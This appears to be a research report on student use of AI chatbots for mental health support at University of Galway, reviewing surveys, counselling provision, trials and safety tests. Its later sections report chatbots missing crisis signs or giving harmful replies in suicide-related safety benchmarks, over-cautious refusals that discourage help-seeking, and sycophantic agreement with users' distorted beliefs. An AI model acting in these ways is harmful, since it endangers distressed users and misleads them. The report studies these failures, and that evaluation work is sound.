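| Hadar Shoval, in Gawel | Adults who use generative AI | – | – | Emotional support, coping advice or other aid | – | Nearly a third |
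| AXA and Laya healthcare | Adults in Ireland | – | Ipsos survey | Mental health support or advice | – | 61% |

### Why the results run from 3% to 66%

The definition of mental health support can change a result more than anything else in the table. In *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations under two definitions. The narrow definition required a real, identifiable person explicitly seeking help with a psychological problem, and 0.21% of the conversations met it. The broad definition included any conversation that at least touched on mental health, and 4.90% met it, 23 times as many.

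Survey answers also depend on how the questions define AI use. In the Cibyl study, 33% of respondents used AI to help manage their mental health, but only 18% named a chatbot as one of the places they turned to when they were struggling. Someone who uses an app to track her moods could be in the first group but not the second. The Galway report uses the phrase "turn to", which Wonkhe's account of the Cibyl study uses only for the 18% figure.

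The topic of the questionnaire matters too. Okechukwu and colleagues point out that many surveys ask people how they use AI and list mental health support as one of the uses. OxWell instead asked pupils where they had found mental health support and listed AI alongside websites, specialist services and other sources. The researchers think this may have lowered their estimate. A 15-year-old who asked ChatGPT why she felt sick before exams could easily tick "advice about feelings" in a survey on chatbots, but not think of that conversation when asked what support she has received.

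Another survey of British teenagers, by the Youth Endowment Fund, a charity that works to prevent youth violence, found a very different figure. NTD's *1 in 4 Teens Turning to AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports it as one in four.

Age explains some of the gap between OxWell and the student surveys. OxWell's respondents had a mean age of 14. In the American survey of November 2025, before weighting, about 10% of those aged 12 to 14 had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, compared with 25% of those aged 18 to 21. But age cannot explain the whole gap. The published American percentages for early 2025 imply a rate of about 8% among those aged 12 to 17. OxWell surveyed pupils of about the same age in nearly the same months and found a third of that rate. The framing of the question is the most likely reason for this difference, though the two countries may also differ.

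These surveys give little idea of how much the recall window affects the result, but the American ones offer a rough guide because they asked users how often they sought advice. In November 2025, 19.2% of respondents had sought mental health advice from AI at some point, and 42.8% of those users did so at least monthly, or about 8% of all respondents. More than half of the 19.2% therefore did not seek advice regularly.

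Recruitment matters as well. Bodner and colleagues found that the average share using AI for mental health was 19% in the five surveys that verified respondents' identities and 35.8% in the fourteen that did not, or gave no details. They cite research suggesting that AI bots may produce 30% to 50% of the responses to such online surveys. Still, the five verified surveys covered very different groups, and one of them, with a result of 47% among 107 community members, raises the average. The other four average 12%. A comparison of so few surveys cannot show that verification caused the difference, since pollsters who check identities may also ask stricter questions.

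Bodner and colleagues' range of 3% to 70% combines different kinds of measures. The lower figure seems to come from Anthropic, which classed 2.9% of 4.5 million conversations with its chatbot Claude as "affective", meaning that they involved emotional support, counselling or similar needs. If someone has 200 conversations with Claude a year and confides in it in two of them, only 1% of their conversations are affective, but a survey would count that person fully as a user. The upper figure appears to come from the children's media charity Common Sense Media, which reported that 72% of American teenagers had used chatbots as "companions". The review's table lists only 12% for emotional or mental health support in the charity's survey of 1,060 teenagers.

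### Shares of AI users and shares of everyone

Hadar Shoval's figure covers only people who already use generative AI, so it needs converting before it can be compared with a share of all adults. If a third of AI users seek mental health support from AI and 70% of people use AI, then about 23% of all people seek support from it (0.33 × 0.70). That is close to Bath's 25.1%. Comparing the original third with Bath's figure would wrongly suggest that adults use AI for support more than students do.

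For students, the correction is now small. *A study of GenAI usage by Design Students* (2026) cites the 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a UK think tank, in which 95% of students used generative AI in some way. That figure covers all uses, mostly academic ones, and is not a rate of mental health use. If Galway students use AI as much as UK students do, 60% of AI users would be 57% of all students. The unclear denominator is therefore a minor problem if the Galway organisers 'counted AI users in general. If they counted only students who had sought mental health support from any source, the true share of all students could be much lower.

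Converting survey figures to the same base does not always bring them closer. The poll for Mental Health UK's *Artificial Intelligence and mental health* put use at 37% of UK adults. Waterman, who links to the communications regulator Ofcom, gives 8% of adults who use chatbots. If 70% of adults use chatbots, that is 5.6% of all adults, which is even further from Mental Health UK's figure. The two surveys must have differed in some other way, such as their questions or how participants were recruited.

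The same problem affects the 27% estimate in the review by Bodner and colleagues. They describe it as a share of AI users, but it combines surveys of AI users with surveys of whole populations, including the Mental Health UK poll. It is best read as a rough average of published results. Their average for university students, 12.3%, has little bearing on Galway in 2026, because the student surveys in their table include a 2024 survey of 428 American students (5%) and a survey of 176 nursing students in northern Jordan (19.9%).

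### Has use simply grown?

A defender of the 60% could argue that the other surveys are out of date. Chatbots have improved quickly, nearly every student now has access to one, and students surveyed in 2024 or 2025 may have only just been starting to use them for support. There is evidence for this. Only 5% of those 428 American students had sought mental health support from a chatbot in early 2024, and later student surveys all give higher figures. The two surveys by McBain's team show a rise from 13.1% to 19.2% in about nine months, an increase of almost half.

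Growth at that speed would still not be enough. In November 2025, 24.1% of Americans aged 18 to 21 had used chatbots for advice, and the same proportional growth would have raised that share to about 37% by September 2026. The rise in that age group had been much smaller, from 22.2% to 24.1%. The 22.2% figure is based on only 147 people, so it could be seven points too high or too low by chance, and the true change could be anything from a slight fall to a substantial rise.

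Regular use may not have grown. In early 2025, 65.5% of the young Americans who sought advice from AI did so at least monthly, which is 8.6% of everyone surveyed. By November, a larger share of respondents had sought advice, but only 42.8% of them did so at least monthly, or 8.2% of everyone surveyed. This would fit a population in which more people had tried it once or twice while the number of regular users stayed the same. The change in wording and the small samples make this uncertain, but a rise in "ever used" doesn't necessarily mean a rise in dependence, because someone who tried a chatbot once in 2023 and disliked it will still be counted in 2030.

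Surveys taken at the same time also differ far too much for growth to be the main explanation. The review's table includes two nationally representative surveys of adults from December 2025. In George Mason University's survey, run from 5 to 8 December, 53.6% used AI to help manage stress, anxiety or other mental health needs. In the other, run from 10 to 15 December, 15% used it for help with mental health or wellbeing. The samples may have come from different countries, but a change in habits within a week can't explain a gap of nearly 40 points. Including "stress" in the question probably made a large difference, since almost everyone experiences it.

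Newer surveys do not consistently report higher figures. Daswani and colleagues submitted their paper in November 2025, so their 66% predates the Galway report by at least ten months. The Cibyl study, whose results came out two months after Galway's, found 33%. The Bath announcement gives no fieldwork dates, and peer review takes time, so the figure at Bath may well have risen since the survey. At the rate of growth in the two American surveys, Bath's 25.1% would take about 20 months to reach 60%, so growth alone would explain the difference only if the Bath students answered that long before the Galway students.

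### The surveys closest to Galway

The Bath study is the best comparison. It covers one university of similar size, includes students with and without mental health problems, and asks about "mental health support", the phrase in the Galway report. Its main weakness is the 9.1% response rate. The American survey of late 2025 has a much better sample, but it includes people who are not students, and only 322 of its respondents were aged 18 to 21. Its result for that group, 24.1%, is still close to Bath's. Cibyl's figure of 33% is recent and comes from many universities, but a large share of its respondents were graduates or over 25.

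These surveys suggest that between a quarter and a third of Galway students have recently used AI for mental health support. In a university of 20,000, that would be about 5,000 to 6,700 people. This range is a judgement, and it could be wrong if Irish students differ from British and American ones. A broad question about whether students had ever done this might give 40%, as it did among the psychology students, and further growth in use since 2025 could raise that figure.

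OxWell's 2.7% is a poor guide to Galway because most of the survey's respondents were children and its question was very different from Galway's. The adult surveys are only slightly better because they include many people in their fifties and sixties. The Irish one would otherwise be the obvious comparison, but it lacks an established question.

The UBC survey shows that a result of 60% or more can occur among students at a single university, and it may show how. If the Galway organisers asked a few hundred volunteers whether they had ever used ChatGPT for anything to do with mental health, and announced the subject at the start, their result is about what the UBC survey would lead us to expect. Self-selection would have to be extreme to produce that result alone. If the true share at Galway were 25%, users would need to be about 4.5 times as likely to answer as other students. A broad question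 combined with moderate self-selection is more plausible. If the true share on such a question were 40%, users would need to be only 2.25 times as likely to answer.

If the original article instead describes a random sample with a good response rate and a six-month window, Galway's figure would be a real outlier. The university would then have reason to ask how its students or services differ, and to repeat the survey soon.

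## Why students turn to chatbots, and what else Galway offers them

It is unclear whether students in the Galway survey were asked why they used AI, so the evidence on reasons comes from users elsewhere. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports the reasons of 73 Belgian psychology students who had used a chatbot for mental health support. *L'impact des usages de l'IA sur la santé mentale des jeunes européens* (2026), an Ipsos bva survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in France, Germany, Sweden and Ireland, reports the reasons of 475 French users. UK adults gave their reasons in the Mental Health UK poll.

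| Reason | Belgian students | French users aged 11 to 25 | UK adult users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always available, or easy to access | 63% | 51% | 41% |
| Easier than talking to a real person | 47% | 40% | – |
| Feeling heard without judgement | – | 36% | – |
| Anonymity, or saying things they tell nobody | 33% | 35% | – |
| Discomfort talking to friends or family | – | – | 24% |
| Using AI for everything anyway | 29% | – | – |
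| Long waits for support | – | – | 24% |
| Cost of professional help | 19% | 19% | – |

A dash means there is no published figure for that reason. The Belgian and French respondents could tick several reasons. The wording also differed between surveys, so small gaps between the columns mean little.

### Reasons that users report

**Availability** came top in all three surveys. A new mother whose father was dying told The Irish Times that she typed to ChatGPT late at night because that was when her feelings overwhelmed her and her therapist wasn't available. But a student who answers "always available" may mean either that the chatbot replies at 3am or that it replies today, when the wait for a counsellor is a fortnight. The published percentages don't separate the two.

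About one user in five in both Belgium and France gave cost as a reason for turning to chatbots. In France, 27% of users with signs of an anxiety disorder cited the price of a psychologist, compared with 14% of other users. Irish figures on cost are much higher, but they cover obstacles to seeking mental health support, and people who find therapy too expensive don't necessarily turn to a chatbot. *Almost half of young adults cite cost issue* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports on these obstacles, and *Cost blocks mental health support* (Conlon, 2026) puts the share at more than four in ten. In *Why Some Seek AI, Others Seek Therapists* (2025), 1,155 people at a university rated AI as more affordable than a therapist, and therapists as better at emotional support. These ratings show what people believed about the price, but not that it determined what they did.

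A quarter of the UK users gave long waits as a reason for turning to chatbots. The Belgian and French results have no category for waiting, although a few Belgian students wrote in that they saw no alternative.

Over a third of the French users wanted to feel heard without judgement, but only 16% said they did not dare see a psychologist. Most of the first group seem to worry about being judged by anyone, so a friendlier counselling service would address only part of that worry. Daswani and colleagues also found that students valued ChatGPT as a non-judgemental place to express their feelings.

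**Privacy from people they know.** Many users keep these conversations to themselves. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 63% of the young Americans who asked chatbots for mental health advice had told nobody about it. Among the Belgian students who were or had been in therapy, 83% had not told their therapist. Silence is weaker evidence of a wish for privacy than a stated reason would be, since people rarely tell others what they type into a search engine either. Privacy concerns can also deter students from using chatbots. The Canadian students who avoided ChatGPT most often cited these concerns, along with inaccurate answers and a lack of human empathy.

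**Habit.** A student who already has ChatGPT open for an essay can ask it about a panic attack without first deciding to use a chatbot. In the Belgian survey, 29% said they used AI for everything, mental health included. That figure could be too low, because people may not notice their own habits. In the French survey, long use made no visible difference. Of those who had used AI for more than six months, 55% discussed personal matters with it, the same share as among all AI users (475 of 859). The figure for all young people was lower, at 48%, because it includes those who never use AI. Groot (2026) found that students were more likely to engage with AI and apps when their mental health declined, which habit alone would not explain.

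Some people turn to chatbots for reasons that have little to do with an unmet need. In France, 38% of users said they asked for personal advice to amuse themselves, and 30% wanted to compare the chatbot's advice with what people close to them had said.

### Reasons that commentators suppose

The Irish Times names access, immediacy and stigma as the reasons for turning to chatbots that recur in interviews and research. Heike Schmidt-Felzmann, who studies the ethics of AI at the University of Galway and practises as a therapist, told the paper how hard things are in Ireland for people who cannot afford private therapy, and called their use of ChatGPT "particularly understandable". The psychotherapist Orlagh Reid pointed to people waiting weeks to see a GP. Mental Health UK's chief executive, Brian Dow, said people turn to AI "often because services are overstretched".

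These are informed opinions, and Schmidt-Felzmann and Reid both see clients, but therapists mostly hear from people who have reached therapy. In their own answers, users strongly emphasised immediacy and put less emphasis on cost and waiting. The commentators may still be right, because a student who has never considered counselling will not list its price or waiting list as a reason, even if both are why she never considered it.

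### Student Counselling at Galway

As an alternative to chatbots, University of Galway offers free counselling to all registered students, whether full-time or part-time, undergraduate or postgraduate. To register, students email the counselling service from their university address, receive a link to some forms, and join the waiting list once they submit them. The service typically offers an appointment within two weeks, but warns that waits can be longer at busy times. Students who tell the service they are in crisis get an appointment the same day.

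Sessions last 50 minutes, in person or online, and the first is an assessment. Most students attend up to four. The standard is one set of sessions per semester, according to University of Galway's *Terms and Conditions*. Students lose an appointment if they don't reply to the offer within 24 hours, or if they miss it without cancelling a day ahead. These rules keep the queue moving, but they are hard on students who feel too low to open their email.

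The service's office hours are 9am to 1pm and 2pm to 5pm on weekdays, with some evening appointments on Tuesdays and Wednesdays during term. It stays open all year except between Christmas and New Year.

The confidentiality rules take up more than one page, and a student who worries about privacy should read them all. Attendance does not appear on a student's record. University of Galway tells students that counsellors share nothing outside the service without consent unless there is a clear and imminent risk to someone's life, or a child protection concern. The terms and conditions also allow "necessary liaison" with the Student Health Unit and the Disability Service, and contact with next of kin in very exceptional cases. The service keeps counselling records for seven years. None of this is unusual for a counselling service, but the service isn't anonymous, and a third of the Belgian users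 wanted anonymity.

University of Galway says it supports "around 10%" of students each year, or roughly 2,000 people. In 2017/18 the number was 1,427 (Kenny, 2019, *Majority of those attending student counselling are female*). If a quarter to a third of Galway students now use AI for mental health support, that is about three times as many as see the counsellors, though often for something much less involved than a counselling session.

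Students who need more than a short course of sessions may end up paying. During the pandemic, RTÉ reported that a Galway commerce student who was having panic attacks turned to private therapy after the college cut its online counselling to four sessions. Private counsellors set their own fees, but at a hypothetical €70 a session, twelve weekly sessions would cost €840. The free service offers to help students find outside support, so students could ask about low-cost options before booking privately.

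Students can also get help at night from services other than chatbots. The crisis text line on 50808 offers what University of Galway describes as support "in any type of crisis", and a student in a shared house can use it without speaking aloud. Samaritans answer the phone on 116 123 at any hour. Students can also join Togetherall, a moderated online community. These services suit different situations, though, and someone who wants help wording a difficult message to a flatmate may not think of that as a crisis and is unlikely to text a crisis line about it.

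### Cara

The university's chatbot, Cara, answers students' queries and also contacts them in campaigns to "check in", according to the HEA. A Student Engagement Team meets weekly to review information from Cara and other sources, look for trends, and decide how to respond, for instance through the weekly student newsletter on wellbeing.

Walsh (2023), in *Three ways AI can support student success and well-being*, writes that the university's virtual assistant freed up staff time and revealed problems that staff could not have predicted. These benefits make a good case for using Cara to learn about students, but they don't show whether it can help someone in distress, which is not its job. Cara is meant for questions such as how to book a counsellor. A student who wants to talk through a break-up at midnight will probably go to ChatGPT instead, and the university will learn nothing from that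 conversation.

### How many students need support

The best recent figures on Irish students' mental health come from a survey of 904 students across the island, which the union AMLÉ ran with Ulster University in autumn 2025. The Gambling Regulatory Authority of Ireland funded it. Murray and colleagues report that 42.8% had difficulties with their mental health often or all the time over the previous year. Such difficulties often or always affected the studies of 34.9%, and 14.3% often or always considered dropping out because of them.

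Struggling students may have been keener to answer, so these percentages may be too high for students in general. Nearly a third of respondents (30.6%) had a formal diagnosis of a mental illness, but the respondents' average score on a standard wellbeing questionnaire was what the researchers call "fairly high". The Ipsos bva results still suggest that the need is real, since a third of the 800 respondents in Ireland scored high enough on the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test for anxiety, to raise suspicion of generalised anxiety disorder. That sample also has weaknesses, as it included children as young as 11 and came from an online panel with quotas.

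The AMLÉ figures most relevant to chatbot use are those on loneliness. Of the students, 26.6% felt lonely often or all the time, and 22% had nobody to talk to about personal or emotional difficulties, so advice to "talk to a friend" is of little use to them.

Aontas na Mac Léinn in Éirinn found that 83.6% of students were aware of mental health services on their campus and 74.1% would know how to access them. But only 52.5% agreed that they would attend counselling if they were struggling, and 25.3% disagreed. About three in ten would be embarrassed to get help, and 36.9% were afraid of mental health problems because of how people might treat them. Just 7.8% thought that needing help was a sign of weakness, so students seem to expect far more stigma from others than they hold themselves.

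Since starting college, 17.6% had used on-campus counselling. This is compatible with Galway's 10% a year, because it covers a student's whole time at college. The published results include no question about AI, so they don't show whether the lonely or embarrassed students are the ones who use chatbots. They show only that the reasons in the table above could apply to many students.

### Do young people in Ireland rely on friends instead?

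According to The Irish Times' *Young people rely on friends and family over online mental health resources* (2026), research from the University of Galway and Ulster University found that young people relied mainly on friends for mental health support, followed by parents and youth workers. That research came two months before SIN's report and seemed to conflict with it.

The research is part of a joint programme, Atlantic Futures, which surveyed people aged 16 to 25 across the island in late 2024 and early 2025 (Atlantic Futures, 2025). The survey's overview also lists friends and family first, followed by health professionals and online resources. The rest of the list differs from the newspaper's, so the two may draw on different parts of the research.

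"Mainly friends" and "60% use AI" can both be true, because a ranking shows where people go most or first, while SIN's figure seems to count anyone who uses AI at all. A student who talks to her housemates about a break-up every evening and asks ChatGPT about it once would fit both results. In Ueda-Ballmer's study, about a third of young adults had discussed their problems with AI, yet most people would still turn first to family or friends. In Ireland, Ipsos bva found that 62% of young people used AI for personal matters such as advice on stress or arguments, but more of them found it easy to discuss their problems with friends than with AI.

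People in distress can find AI about as easy to talk to as friends. Among French respondents with signs of an anxiety disorder, 58% found it easy to discuss their problems with AI and 55% with friends. That difference is too small to support a firm conclusion, but among less anxious respondents the figures were 49% for AI and 74% for friends.

Atlantic Futures also found that half of its respondents had used no digital resource for their mental health and only 18% were aware of chatbots as one, which is harder to reconcile with the 60% figure. If respondents had ChatGPT in mind when they answered, at most half could have used AI for support. Many probably didn't think of it, because the survey asked about digital mental health technologies, a phrase that may not bring a general-purpose chatbot to mind. The survey is also older than SIN's and covers different people. *Can Digital Technologies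 Support the Mental Health of Young People* (2024) reports that 32% of the first 56 respondents were not in education. The survey therefore neither confirms nor refutes the Galway figure.

More usefully for Galway, University of Galway's *Cross-border research calls for trusted, youth-centred digital mental health supports* (2026) reports that young people want digital tools mainly for "light-touch emotional regulation", such as grounding, distraction and short check-ins, and not for therapy. The Belgian students used chatbots in much the same way. More than two thirds rarely discussed their mental health with one, none did so daily, and four in five usually chatted for no more than 15 minutes. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) suggests that English adolescents also use AI to supplement other help, not replace it.

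### Do long waits cause AI use?

There is little evidence for the common and plausible explanation that waiting lists lead people to use AI. The most direct evidence is that a quarter of UK users named long waits as a reason. Even if none of them would have used a chatbot had help come sooner, the share of UK adults using AI for mental health support would have fallen only from 37% to about 28%. The actual fall would have been smaller, since some of them would surely have used one anyway.

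Galway's own history doesn't support long waits as the explanation very well either. Kenny reported that in 2017/18 the average wait for ongoing counselling was 17.7 days, and that demand exceeded the service's capacity in the weeks before exams. The university now aims for 10 working days. The two figures measure slightly different things, but there is no sign in them that waits have grown. ChatGPT, however, appeared in between. Waits could still affect who uses it, but they cannot by themselves explain the rise in use.

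Comparing busy and quiet weeks at Galway would not show whether longer waits lead students to use chatbots. Waits are longest before exams, but students are also more anxious then and spend more time revising with chatbots, so their AI use would probably rise even if waits stayed the same.

A better test would compare two universities before and after one of them shortened its wait. Suppose Galway hired more counsellors and AI use among its students went from 30% to 33% in a year, while at a similar university with an unchanged wait it went from 30% to 38%. The estimated effect of the shorter wait would be

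(33 − 30) − (38 − 30) = −5 percentage points

The comparison assumes that use would otherwise have grown equally at both universities. That is a strong assumption, and making it credible would require data from several earlier years.

The strongest test would be a lottery for extra appointments, when the service gains some, among students on the waiting list who are not in crisis. Two weeks later, the service would ask everyone in the lottery whether they had used a chatbot for support. Any difference beyond chance between winners and losers would be an effect of the wait. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in chatbot use from 50% to 40%, the service would need about 385 students in each group, or more than a third of the students it sees in a year. The result would apply only to students who had registered, and would miss those who never did because they had heard the wait was long.

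None of the surveys described here ran a test of either kind. The Belgian survey gives one reason for doubt, because 58% of its student users were in therapy or had been, so most had managed to get professional help at some point. A quick appointment would not have met all of their needs either, since a counsellor who is free the next morning is not available at midnight.

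## How to judge whether a chatbot helps or harms

A student who feels calmer after talking to ChatGPT can't know whether the chatbot was the reason. People look for help when they feel worst, and many would feel better a few days later whatever they did. To test a chatbot's effect, researchers run a randomised controlled trial, which assigns people by chance to a chatbot or to a comparison group. The groups are then alike on average at the start, so if one improves much more than the other, the treatment is the likely reason.

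Trials measure common, modest changes well, but they usually miss rare, serious harm. If one user in 10,000 were seriously harmed, a trial with 200 users would have about a 2% chance of including at least one of them. Most evidence on harm therefore comes from individual cases and from safety tests, in which researchers run scripted or simulated conversations with a chatbot and grade its replies.

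### What trials have found

Researchers at Dartmouth College in the United States ran the best-known trial, of a therapy chatbot called Therabot, and published it in NEJM AI in 2025. Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) gives the main results. Two later trials tested other purpose-built chatbots on students. *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues) covers a trial of the therapy chatbot Kai in Israel, and *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers one of a wellbeing app called Flourish in the United States.

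Trials of general-purpose chatbots are rarer. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary ChatGPT with a therapy chatbot and with no intervention. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a Canadian trial of "Sam", a chatbot that researchers set up to act as a caring friend.

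| Trial | People | Length | Comparison | Main result | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot, Dartmouth | 210 adults | Four weeks | Waiting list | Users' depressive symptoms fell 51%, anxiety symptoms 31% | – |
| Kai, Shoshani and colleagues | 995 distressed students | 12 weeks | Group therapy; waiting list | Anxiety 2.15 points and depression 1.99 points lower than on the waiting list | About 35% by three-month follow-up |
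| Flourish, Cachia and colleagues | 486 students | Six weeks | Waiting list | More positive mood (d = 0.33), no effect on depression, anxiety or stress | – |
| ChatGPT, Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults | Three weeks | Therapy chatbot; no intervention | Depression 2.47 points lower than with no intervention (d = 0.44) | 37% or 52% |
| "Sam", UBC | 296 first-semester students | Two weeks | Texting another student; a one-sentence journal | Loneliness no lower than with the journal | – |

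Here d is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out individual scores are. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. A dash means the figure is not established.

The Therabot percentages look much more impressive than the other results, partly because they compare users with their own earlier scores. If symptoms also fell by, say, 20% among people on the waiting list, the chatbot accounts for only part of the 51% drop. Still, *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), which is wary of chatbots as mental health support, describes the Therabot trial as the most rigorous to date.

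Kai's effect was modest on average. Its advantage over the waiting list was about two points on both the anxiety questionnaire (GAD-7, scored from 0 to 21) and the depression questionnaire (PHQ-9, scored from 0 to 27). Kuta and colleagues put the smallest clinically important difference at about 3.7 points on the GAD-7 and 3.3 on the PHQ-9. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* reports a more flattering figure, that 57.9% of Kai users who began with clinical anxiety dropped below the clinical range. Both can be true, because a student just above the cut-off needs to improve by only a point to cross it.

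Kai also reduced anxiety more than face-to-face group therapy did, by 2.17 points. Its lead over the waiting list was almost the same, so group therapy had no measurable effect on anxiety in this trial, and beating it is weak evidence that Kai could match a good counsellor. For depression, Kai did no better than group therapy (Psychiatric News, *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults*). The students rated their own symptoms. The lead researcher, Anat Shoshani, is also chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai (Dolan, 2026, *Conversational AI shows promise in easing symptoms of anxiety and depression*).

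The trial by Kuta and colleagues is the closest match for a Galway student who uses ChatGPT. They asked 60 people to talk to ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, three times a week for at least ten minutes. Depression scores fell by 2.47 points more than in the group with no intervention, again less than a clinically important difference. The researchers found no significant effect on anxiety, wellbeing or a second depression scale. They had also not planned the comparison with no intervention as a main test, and when a trial measures several outcomes, one can come out positive by chance.

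Dropout makes the result less reliable. According to the paper's text, 92 of the 147 participants completed the final questionnaire, but a table lists 76 dropouts, which would leave 71. People with a better opinion of AI were more likely to stay. The participants were 38 years old on average, and the researchers excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment. They reported no safety incidents, but even if they had followed all 60 ChatGPT users to the end, zero incidents would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

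About a quarter of the Irish students AMLÉ surveyed felt lonely often or all the time, so loneliness deserves separate attention. In the Canadian trial, students felt less negative after talking to the chatbot Sam than after writing in a journal, but two weeks later they were no less lonely. Only students who had texted a randomly chosen fellow student became less lonely, by about nine percent according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Sam expressed more empathy than the human partners did, but lead author Ruo-Ning Li suspects that students also needed the chance to support someone else.

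Flourish did reduce loneliness slightly compared with a waiting list. Its chatbot suggests exercises that involve other people, such as complimenting someone, and Cachia and colleagues suspect this explains the result. Three of the six researchers have ties to the company, two as employees and board members and one as an adviser with shares. The trial could not separate the effect of the exercises from that of the rest of the app, but together with the Canadian result it suggests that a chatbot may help a lonely student more by encouraging them to interact with other people than by keeping them company.

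### Why waiting lists flatter a treatment

People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing yet, so they miss the hope and attention that come with any new treatment. Some may also put off other remedies because they expect to get the chatbot later. A treatment can therefore produce better results than a waiting list even if its content adds little.

Suppose three groups all start with an average depression score of 14. After a month, chatbot users average 9, people who wrote a nightly diary average 10, and people on a waiting list average 12. The chatbot users improved by five points, which is three points more than the waiting-list group but only one point more than the diary group. A press release could truthfully report any of these three numbers.

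*Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed trials with university students and grouped them by what the chatbots were compared with. Against waiting lists and similarly weak alternatives, chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.44. An effect of 0.41 means a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 61% chance of scoring better on depression than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group (50% would mean no effect).

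Two trials compared a problem-solving chatbot called MYLO with ELIZA, a 1960s program that mostly turns a user's statements back into questions. MYLO showed no reliable advantage. Both trials predate ChatGPT and were too small to settle much. They don't prove that modern chatbots help people only by giving them attention and hope, but they show why researchers need to test that possibility.

Pooled results for anxiety differ between reviews, even when chatbots are tested against weak comparisons. Another review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a similar effect on depression (0.40) but almost none on anxiety (0.03) across eight studies with 1,161 people. The evidence that chatbots slightly relieve depression over a few weeks is therefore stronger than the evidence that they do the same for anxiety.

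### From a therapy chatbot to ChatGPT

A good result for Therabot or Kai does not show that ChatGPT works, because the products differ. Therabot's developers trained it on material drawn from evidence-based psychotherapy. Kai adds daily check-ins and structured exercises to its conversations. Reichman University's *Therapy at your fingertips* describes Kai's human support team, which is on call around the clock and receives an alert when the system detects acute risk, whereas a student using a general-purpose chatbot has no such team.

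Trial conditions also matter because they differ from ordinary use. Researchers screen participants, remind them to take part and tell them roughly how much to use the chatbot, whereas a student outside a trial can talk to one for four hours.

Kuta and colleagues found almost no difference between ChatGPT and the therapy chatbot on the PHQ-9 (d = 0.03). The margin of uncertainty included a moderate advantage for either, so this result doesn't establish that purpose-built design adds nothing. The trial also wasn't meant to test how the chatbots respond in a crisis, where design probably matters most, and it used GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in the winter of 2024–25, since replaced by newer models.

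### Missed signs of crisis

People in danger do not always say so. They may ask a practical question or make a joke, and a chatbot can answer the literal words without responding to the danger. It also has only the text, so it cannot see that someone has been crying, as a counsellor can.

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. That is 1.2 million people a week, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. If all 20,000 or so Galway students used ChatGPT weekly and had such conversations at the same rate as users worldwide, about 30 would have one in a given week. This is only a rough indication, because students may differ from other users and OpenAI's detection is imperfect.

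OpenAI updated ChatGPT at about the same time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that the share of replies that fell short dropped by 65% to 80% after the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts. On OpenAI's own tests, the share of acceptable replies about suicide rose from 77% to 91%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. These figures are for a model that is now a year old.

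The most detailed test of 2026 models comes from the data company Scale AI. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm. Clinicians wrote the users' messages and the criteria for a good reply, and three AI models graded the replies. The median model met 71.4% of the criteria, weighted by importance, and the best met 88.4%. Reference replies that clinicians prepared met 98.7%.

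The models were better at recognising a crisis than at acting on it. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model fully recognised the crisis, it left out at least one step towards help that the clinicians wanted, such as a suitable crisis service. In most of those conversations, the model still offered some way to reach a person, but in 18% of them, or about 6% of all fully recognised crises, the final reply offered none. In about 2% of all fully recognised crises, the model never offered one.

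Neither the brand nor the version number was a reliable guide to a model's score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, ahead of the higher-numbered Muse Spark 1.3. Meta's older Llama 4 Maverick scored lowest, meeting only 41.2% of the criteria and often failing to detect that anyone was in danger. Scores also depended on reply length, because a longer reply has more room to meet the criteria. However, a frightened person may not read a long reply to the end.

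Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the research organisation FAR.AI tested the public versions of chatbots, the ones a student would use. In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026), an AI model played six people in suicidal crisis, from a teenager to an elderly person, in 960 conversations of 20 turns each. Another AI model flagged harmful behaviour by the chatbots, which ranged from playing down the person's distress to giving dangerous information.

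GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 were clearly the safest, averaging 2.1 and 1.4 flags per conversation, but nearly half of their conversations contained at least one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was in the middle. Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0 flags, and the companion apps Character.AI and Replika, which offer relationships with artificial characters, together averaged 15.1. These results describe the products in mid-2026. GPT-5.4, the AI model that did the flagging, is from the same family as GPT-5.5, so the test is worth repeating with an independent judge.

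Too much caution can also do harm. Rein and colleagues cite research in which clinically inadequate refusals discouraged people from seeking help. A student who writes that an assignment is "killing" her and gets a helpline number may keep quiet later, when she is in real trouble.

### Agreement with a distorted belief

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter users when it should disagree. It arises partly because companies train chatbots on people's ratings of replies, and people often prefer replies that agree with them. The chatbot also gets only the user's side of a story, so if a student writes that his flatmates are plotting to get rid of him, it has no other account to compare with his.

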